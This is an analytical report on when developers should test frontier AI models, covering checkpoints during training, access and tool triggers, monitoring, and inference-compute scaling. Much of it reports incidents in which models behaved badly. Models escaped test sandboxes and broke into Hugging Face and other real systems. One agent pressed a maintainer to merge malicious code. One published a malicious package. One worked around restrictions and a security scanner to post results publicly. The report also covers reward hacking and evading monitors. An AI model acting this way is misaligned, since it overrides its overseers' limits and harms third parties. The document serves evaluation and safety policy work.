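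OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for tests during development only if the company's forecasts and its analysis of possible harms suggested a severe risk before release. OpenAI would then choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development". Before it released GPT-4o, more than 100 external testers worked for several months with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

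### After each phase of post-training

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported the effect of applying reinforcement learning to a base model straight after pre-training, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The share of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. By DeepSeek's later figures, this phase took about 100,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2.7 million for pre-training. Raw compute therefore rose by about 4%, too little to trigger a test under a rule based on a twofold or fourfold increase.

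Competition mathematics is not a dangerous skill, and other abilities may have improved less. Part of the gain also came from longer answers, which used more inference compute per problem. Still, the case fits the earlier estimates of large gains from post-training, and the developer measured the effect directly. It is safest to assume that any new phase of reinforcement learning could significantly change a model's capabilities until a test suggests otherwise.

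A company that follows this rule would test at the end of each phase, and the order of the phases affects what the developer learns. It can best measure dangerous skills after the model has learned to use tools but before it has learned to refuse harmful requests, since refusals hide skills, and can best test the refusals afterwards. A single test at the end would not distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that refuses to use it, unless the developer has kept a version without the refusals.

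OpenAI's framework says that models it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from a model below the High danger level will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.) This exemption is sensible for compression but a little circular for fine-tuning, because developers usually find such a reason by running a test. A short automated test after fine-tuning would be an easy precaution.

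At this stage, the developer can still respond to evaluation results by keeping the model from staff, adding safeguards, repeating the phase with different data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

### During long reinforcement-learning runs

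If a training phase lasts for months, waiting until it ends to evaluate the model is a poor plan. The developer needs triggers during the phase, for example once a week or after a set number of training steps.

Evaluating a model during these runs can also catch reward hacking, where the model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task. In pre-training the model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning it often runs code and uses tools, and it gets a reward when it succeeds. If it hacks the reward, training will strengthen that behaviour. An evaluator who sees this early can have the faulty task removed before the model has practised the behaviour many more times. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, with limits that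 would block further progress.

The guidelines also recommend using checkpoints, after a safety analysis, to probe the isolated environment for gaps before the model in training finds them. This tests the containment, and a good result can become outdated as soon as the next checkpoint is better at hacking.

Short tests may miss what happens in long tasks. When a few OpenAI staff used a model built for long-running work, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that evaluations should match real use in the kind and length of task. This is awkward for a weekly checkpoint test, because a realistic test of a model that will work for two days at a time also takes two days.

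### Harm before release in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the main argument for testing during training was that a developer might otherwise find a dangerous capability too late. Two incidents at OpenAI added a more direct reason, which is that a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

In July, OpenAI switched off certain safeguards for routine internal tests of its models' hacking skills, so that the results would show the models' true capabilities. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model did much of this alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and both were trying to solve the test. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes how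 the models reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that customer data was not affected.

The incident complicates the case for more trigger points, because the harm came from an evaluation. Strong elicitation requires capable tools, high effort and weak safeguards. These conditions also make a test dangerous, so scheduling more hacking tests creates more dangerous settings. Lighter tests that use a fixed set of questions without tools are safer because they give the model little to act with, but a test of agents needs real containment, however short it is.

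The same technical report also describes two earlier signs, unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Scheduled capability tests would not have picked up either event, but a rule that makes an unexplained incident a trigger might have.

The second incident happened during training on 20 September, when a research model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The reported consequences were much smaller than in July, but OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

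### From the 2025 framework to safety cases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 focused on deployment. It defined two danger levels for each type of risk: High, the lower, and Critical. A High model needed security controls during development, but its other safeguards were due only before release or, for hacking skills, also before large-scale internal use. Only a Critical model needed the full set of safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. The framework's guideline for that case was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

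The July incident is probably an example of this gap. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in hacking, so the framework required security controls while staff tested it, but not the safeguards against a model acting on its own. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for such behaviour were not running during those evaluations.

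The rule for Critical models got its first serious test a few weeks later. Internal evaluations of Astra, then still in development, took a few days and showed large advances in hacking. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

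OpenAI's slowdown fell short of the halt described in its framework, because work that met the new requirements could continue. In OpenAI's defence, it acted on a result it had not yet confirmed, and the framework called for a halt only until suitable standards existed. But the August post lists the new controls without saying whether they amount to a Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its rule or softened it.

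On 18 August, OpenAI went beyond the framework. It disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was false. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI could stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

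The September guidelines then proposed a trigger at the start of the most powerful runs. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, and ideally a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

- the training team argues its case on alignment training, containment and monitoring;
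- someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it;
- senior leaders from research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run;
- if staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically;
- if a new problem such as a security flaw may undermine the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

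A safety case usually concerns a finished system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Before a training run, that system does not exist yet. The team knows the starting model but has to argue about every version the run might produce, so the argument has to rely mostly on containment and monitoring, which the team can test beforehand. OpenAI similarly says in its November post that it relies more on those two layers during training because alignment is less certain then. It has also cut frontier training off from the live internet.

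It is unclear how far these promises bind OpenAI. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the EU and Californian rules in mind, mainly covers models it has already released. However, some outside checking has begun. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff can access training checkpoints and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but objects that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

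### Do frequent checkpoint tests cost too much and say too little?

Developers can object that constant testing slows training down and produces numbers that nobody can interpret. Public figures on the cost of checkpoint tests are scarce, but a rough calculation is possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and producing an answer takes about two. Suppose a first run uses 20 trillion tokens, and an automated test has 5,000 tasks of 50,000 tokens each, or 250 million tokens. Then

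cost of one test / cost of the run = (2 × 2.5 × 10^8) / (6 × 2 × 10^13) ≈ 0.0004%

A hundred daily tests would add 0.04%. If longer tasks needed 100 times as many tokens, daily testing would add about 4%, which a developer would notice, and weekly testing would add about 0.6%.

The tests need not delay the training run, because evaluators work on a copy of the model while training continues. The run takes longer if the developer pauses training to wait for the results. A six-hour pause every week makes a run about 4% longer, so it makes sense to pause only when a bad result would change the next step.

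OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that monitoring, security and pauses are greater burdens. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI also says its new security standards have been very expensive and caused major delays. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total.

The complaint that the tests reveal little is fair for agent tests run on raw checkpoints every few days, since the scores will be low and mean almost nothing, but it is weak once a model can use tools. The evaluations of Astra took days, and their results changed what OpenAI's own staff were allowed to do with the model well before release. This is a single case, and expert judgement contributed to the conclusion, but trigger points exist to inform this kind of decision.

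### Periodic tests and continuous monitoring

A periodic test measures what a model can do under conditions the evaluator chooses, while monitoring continuously tracks what the model actually does. Neither can replace the other. Monitoring may reveal nothing alarming about a model that could build a weapon but hasn't had the occasion to, and a test can't detect a break-in that happens after it ends.

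The July incident shows that testing on a fixed schedule helps little with the second problem. More than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and the breach of Hugging Face. A weekly test has about an 18% chance (30 divided by 168) of falling within a given 30-hour window, and even then it would probably measure skill and not detect the escape.

OpenAI has replayed the recorded events through its expanded monitoring system and reports that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. Diario TI points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. The replay also used the same incident that prompted the improvements, so success was to be expected. The September alert is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do, but the model had already reached the internet when the system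 flagged it.

Monitoring is also selective. The Tribune reports that the system covers every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A developer must therefore test roughly how capable a model is before deciding which runs to monitor.

The monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and they work less well if the model stops writing down its plans, which training can cause. OpenAI therefore evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour, both during training and before deployment. For a developer that relies on monitoring, this may be the most useful light test to repeat at each checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run.

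## Triggers set by access and tools

A model can need a new test even if its parameters have not changed, because the harm it can do depends on who uses it and what it can access. Suppose ten researchers run 1,000 sessions with a new model without a serious failure. The failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the developer then opens the model to all staff and they run 300,000 sessions, that rate would mean 900 failures. More users also make misuse more likely. If one person in 100,000 would use a model to plan a serious crime, a team of 50 very probably includes no such person, while ten million users would include about a hundred.

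Tools make each failure more serious. A model that mistakes one company for another in a chat window gives a wrong answer. In one of the incidents described below, a model with hacking tools and internet access made that kind of mistake and broke into a real company's systems.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has the developer run a light test before it gives new teams access to the model, before it grants the model new tools or other abilities, and before it uses the model to run significant internal operations. A compute trigger falls due when the model has already changed, but the developer decides when to widen access and can wait for the test result first.

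### Widening access one step at a time

A new model's first users are usually a few researchers at the company that trained it. They know it is experimental and may use it without the filters that later users get. At this point the model starts to act on real computers, so the test should check whether it can escape the environment meant to contain it and whether monitoring detects attempts to do so. The developer can withdraw access within minutes.

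When a developer opens a model to the whole company, the model gains many users who expect it to work, and access to internal documents, source code and perhaps the systems that train and protect the next model. A fixed set of questions reveals little about such use. A better light test is to run the model on a sample of the tasks that staff intend to give it, at their real length, and count how often it ignores an instruction or works around a restriction. The developer can still withdraw the model later, but it is harder to remove all the code the model has written by then.

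Trusted outside testers often get a more dangerous version of a model than the public does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of model access. Black-box testers can only query the model and read its output, sometimes with refusals and filters removed. Grey-box testers also see some of its internal values, and white-box testers see all of them and can fine-tune the model. Deeper access makes testers less likely to overlook a dangerous skill. But a malicious tester could use a version without refusals for a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably control these risks with measures common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to the task. The developer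 therefore has to check the testers' setup as well as the model before giving them access.

An evaluation schedule that lists only ordinary staff and the public can miss groups such as contractors, who are neither. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats had no such filters from May 2025 until April 2026. It is safer to define the trigger by the access people receive, for example "before anyone outside the research team can use the model without its filters".

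A public interface allows strangers to use the model, including some who will work hard to misuse it. The most important test here is whether people or automated programs can get past the model's safeguards, such as refusals and filters. The developer keeps a good deal of control because it can log requests, add filters and switch the service off, but it can't undo harm that users have already done.

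Fine-tuning access lets customers change the model's parameters, usually on the developer's own servers. Test results from the original model may then no longer apply, because further training can weaken refusals. The developer should fine-tune a copy through the same service that customers will use, with the kind of data a malicious customer might upload, and test the result. The developer can later close the service and delete the fine-tuned versions it hosts.

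Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) for download is the one step that a developer can't reverse. Anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards, fine-tune the model, connect it to any tool and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing. The developer can't recall the copies, monitor their use or correct their faults. A test therefore has to cover everything that skilled users might later do with the model, including with tools that don't exist yet, which is too much for a light test. METR's example framework calls for a full assessment whenever a model's affordances change materially. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only through an interface would surely qualify.

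### OpenAI's suspended internal deployment

The long-horizon model mentioned in the previous section, which OpenAI gave to a few of its staff and then withdrew, shows what a developer can learn from even very limited access. During an internal evaluation, the model was told to post results only on the company's messaging system, but it also submitted them to a public code repository after spending an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, which had therefore looked adequate. In another case, the model got round a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem.

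OpenAI found that its models got worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

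The case is good evidence that a limited first stage can expose failures that earlier tests missed. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI gives no counts of sessions, failures or catches. The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The first stage also wasn't fully contained. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the programming contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

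OpenAI concludes that developers should start with limited access, turn the failures they see into tests, and widen access only after the model has passed them. This is the main argument for staged release. The argument holds only if the stages are far enough apart for staff to find failures and build tests, and if each stage involves the kind of tasks that the next group of users will set.

### Internet access, granted and accidental

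In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

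Broken down by model, the figures are more useful for setting triggers:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models had the same internet access, yet nearly all the trouble came from one of them. The percentages are rough because the numbers are small and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Zero in 44 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Still, the table supports AISI's diagnosis that it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." A rule that required a test only when someone introduced internet access would not have helped, because AISI had introduced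 it long before. The trigger has to apply to the combination of model and permission, so that each new model is tested even with permissions its predecessors already had.

Models at Anthropic had internet access that nobody there had decided to grant. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported on a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. Across six of them, Claude models reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company had left the connection open. In the incident with the most serious impact, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another,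 Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it.

A later and fuller assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It also withdrew part of the company's July explanation, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly. Its tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe.

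Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate 1,000 ordinary test runs would have about a 96% chance of not showing the behaviour at all. However, a developer can design a test that provokes it much more often. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, with a task that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. At 30%, ten runs have a 97% chance of showing the behaviour. A light test before a model gets internet access can therefore be short if it puts the model under the right kind of pressure. AISI's findings are consistent with this, since some of its agents wrongly believed that they could not solve the exercise within the rules, although others broke the rules with a permitted solution available.

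The simulation may not predict real behaviour well. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from these results, and a developer that uses such a test should be equally cautious about good results.

### Code, credentials and unsupervised time

Internet access is most dangerous when combined with other affordances. A model that can run code can act on what it finds online, and every password it obtains may open another system. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of the 15 systems to get into more of a security company's infrastructure. All credentials within the model's reach therefore matter, including any that staff have left in files or settings. A test can plant decoy passwords and record whether the model uses them.

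When a model works unsupervised for longer, it has more time to find a way around an obstacle, and people notice later. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A one-hour test would have ended long before that, and even OpenAI's long-horizon model took an hour to get past its restrictions. So when a developer lets a model work longer without review, the test should last about as long as the new limit. The developer can automate the test and run many copies in parallel.

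### Writing a trigger that someone can check

"Before the model receives write access to production systems" is a much better trigger than "before the model becomes significantly more autonomous", because two people at the same company could disagree about whether the latter had been reached. Write access to production systems is permission to change the live systems on which a company runs its services. The company's access-control system records when an administrator grants this permission, so an inspector can check whether the test came first.

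By this standard, METR's phrase "significant internal operations" needs a list of the operations it covers. The hypothetical triggers below show how a developer could word the conditions for each affordance.

| Affordance | Checkable trigger | Record that settles the matter | Possible light test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Before any run in which this model version can reach an address outside the company | Network rules, plus a connection attempt from inside the environment | A task without a permitted solution, in a simulated network with a way out |
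| Code execution | Before the model can run commands without a person approving each one | Permission settings of the scaffold | Coding tasks with chances to delete or alter unrelated files |
| Credentials | Before the model receives write access to production systems | Access-control log | Work on a copy of those systems, with decoy passwords |
| Unsupervised operation | Before the time between human reviews exceeds four hours, and again at each doubling | Session logs | A task of the new length, with an early instruction that still applies at the end |

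The internet row relies on a connection attempt because Anthropic's case showed that the paperwork can be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets similar rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards. By default the test environment has no internet access, and the testers verify this before every evaluation. They also confirm that the task is solvable and let the model try to break out under close supervision before the real runs begin. They must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Anthropic follows the same practices and has built a classifier that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can therefore detect an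 unplanned change in access, which a trigger tied only to management decisions cannot.

Access can also grow in steps too small to reach any trigger, for instance when a team adds one colleague a day. As with compute, the remedy is to measure total growth since the last test. A developer could test again whenever the number of users has doubled since then.

Access triggers can also require too many tests. A large company may issue new credentials to AI agents every hour, and nobody will run an evaluation for each one. Grouping permissions into classes, such as "read internal code" and "change production systems", keeps the number manageable. With six classes and five new model versions a year, the developer runs at most 30 tests a year, one for each version's first use of each class. The developer can also build the trigger into its access-control software, so that an administrator can't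 grant a permission without a valid test result for that model version.

### Internal use and user numbers in the law

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) covers even models that nobody outside the company can use. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they give the Office another reasonable schedule in writing. The summaries are confidential, and the digest of the bill on Plural Policy lists such assessments among the documents exempt from California's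 public-records law.

The reporting duty follows a fixed schedule, so a developer could open a model to its whole staff the day after sending a summary and not report on it for three months. Two other parts of the law are closer to access triggers. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A large developer's published framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model extensively in-house. The law sets no numerical threshold for "extensively", so each company must choose its own, much as signatories of the EU Code choose their trigger points.

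Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists criteria, including user numbers, by which the European Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk even if its training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under point (f), the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Point (g) adds the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold. Like the compute threshold, these criteria help determine which models the rules cover, but they don't specify when a test is due.

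A developer could still use the number of users as a trigger of its own, but it would have to choose what to count. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting the people who send a model more than a certain number of requests in a month. The companies that host a model can do this easily, but outsiders depend on those companies' reports because downloads, news coverage and surveys are poor substitutes. Counts of business customers can be badly misleading, because a single customer may build an app that serves millions of people. The paper therefore proposes that the app's operator report its users too, and accepts some double counting.

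A growing number of users also calls for different tests than a new tool does. The risks that come from reach alone are mostly biases. A slight political slant hardly matters in a model with 500 users, but it could influence public debate when tens of millions of people consult the model every week, even if the model isn't especially capable. Röttger and colleagues consider these risks less severe than those of frontier capabilities but almost certainly present already. A sensible light test at this trigger would repeat a fixed set of questions on contested topics and check for slanted or false answers. Another hacking test would add little.

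### What access triggers miss

Access triggers have two advantages. They require evaluation before anyone is exposed to the new risk, and a developer can usually anticipate them because someone has to approve the new users or grant the permission. It is less certain how easily others can see them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic did not identify the January incident until August, about seven months later. An access trigger is easy to observe only when the developer keeps accurate records of what its models can reach.

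The greater weakness of access triggers is that they don't prompt a new evaluation while access stays the same. Suppose 30 researchers get access to a model in January and receive a stronger checkpoint every week until June. The researchers and their tools haven't changed, so no access trigger applies, though the June model may be far more dangerous than the one the developer tested in January. Labs do keep strong models internal. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, and the breach of Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI wrote in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

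Brundage and colleagues argue that outside audits should cover internal deployment, since a system can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They also want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. If a light test followed this rule, the result for January's model would be valid only for that version with those tools, and would expire when the researchers switched to the next checkpoint.

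The number of users also becomes less informative as agents do more of the work. A researcher who runs one copy of a model in January and 1,000 copies in June still counts as one user. For internal deployment, a developer would do better to count agents or hours of agent work, and to treat each new checkpoint that staff start using as a new grant of access.

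## Triggers set by inference compute

A developer can raise a finished model's inference compute just by changing its settings, so the model's capability can rise overnight without a new training run as advance warning.

The most direct way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts, and a person or program selects the best one or takes the most common answer. Several agents can also divide a task among themselves, which combines both approaches. A better scaffold can also let the model use more computation. For example, a scaffold that summarises the model's earlier work lets it continue past the amount of text it can process at once. Other scaffold improvements only reduce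 wasted computation, so the model does better while using less.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and 87% in 100. A tester who makes ten attempts will therefore probably see only failures, even though a user who makes 100 will probably succeed at least once.

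The formula overestimates success when attempts are correlated. In the extreme case, a model averages 2% because it always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, so further attempts add nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports a less extreme case. It tested models on 68 mathematical conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. A program checked every proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at five of the conjectures and in none of 172 attempts at 56 others, an overall success rate of about 7%. If every attempt had had the same independent 7% chance, Astra would have solved about a dozen of these 61 conjectures at least once, rather than five. The comparison is rough because budgets differed between attempts, but Astra was clearly much more likely to solve some conjectures than others.

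The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. This is easy in hacking, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. It is much harder with a long scientific protocol, where a user who receives 100 different answers may have no way to find the correct one. The AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering medical questions often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting only the first or last answer therefore lowered the medical scores sharply, but made no difference on a test of software repairs. In a small pilot, a language model that selected the best answer recovered much of the loss on some tests.

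McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on questions that need expert knowledge, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on difficult mathematics, where three of the newer models did worse. A light test made up of many short attempts could therefore underrate the newest models. The gains were largest on the two tests of written answers, where a real user would have the most trouble picking out the correct answer.

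### Gains from larger budgets

The evidence is strongest for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with limits of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain would equal about 5 percentage points per doubling, or 18 points per tenfold increase.

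The effect on time horizons is larger still. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task, so a low limit rules out the longest tasks however skilled the model is. No tested model could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network with a limit below 30 million tokens.

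*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from increasing inference compute from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get these gains. AISI later found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens.

AISI nevertheless keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some purposes. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A fixed low limit lets evaluators compare models over time, but a developer that wants to know how dangerous its model could be needs a high one.

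Outside hacking, the gains from a larger budget vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other tests, counting successes within evaluators' usual budget and within a much larger one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
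| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. AISI's summary of this research gives a gain of about 25% on software tasks, which differs from the table because AISI counted from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas the table's gains start from budgets that were already large. Most of the improvement on software tasks came at budgets smaller than those. On the medical test, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual small budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

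Adamczewski and Bloom measured budgets in dollars. In the main run, each model got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the main run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the total of five is not a benchmark score, because the agent's setup changed along with the budget.

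An accident in the main run gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs using a cheaper model's rates. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572, and in one of them Astra solved a third conjecture at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this solution from the score, but it meant that nearly doubling the budget, with the setup unchanged, had raised the number of conjectures solved from two to three. One extra solution is weak evidence, though it agrees with AISI's finding that some successes come late.

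Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Solvers outside Epoch did not have to keep to its budget, so the higher count can't be used to measure how much the extra computation contributed.

### Compute or scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort.

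| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

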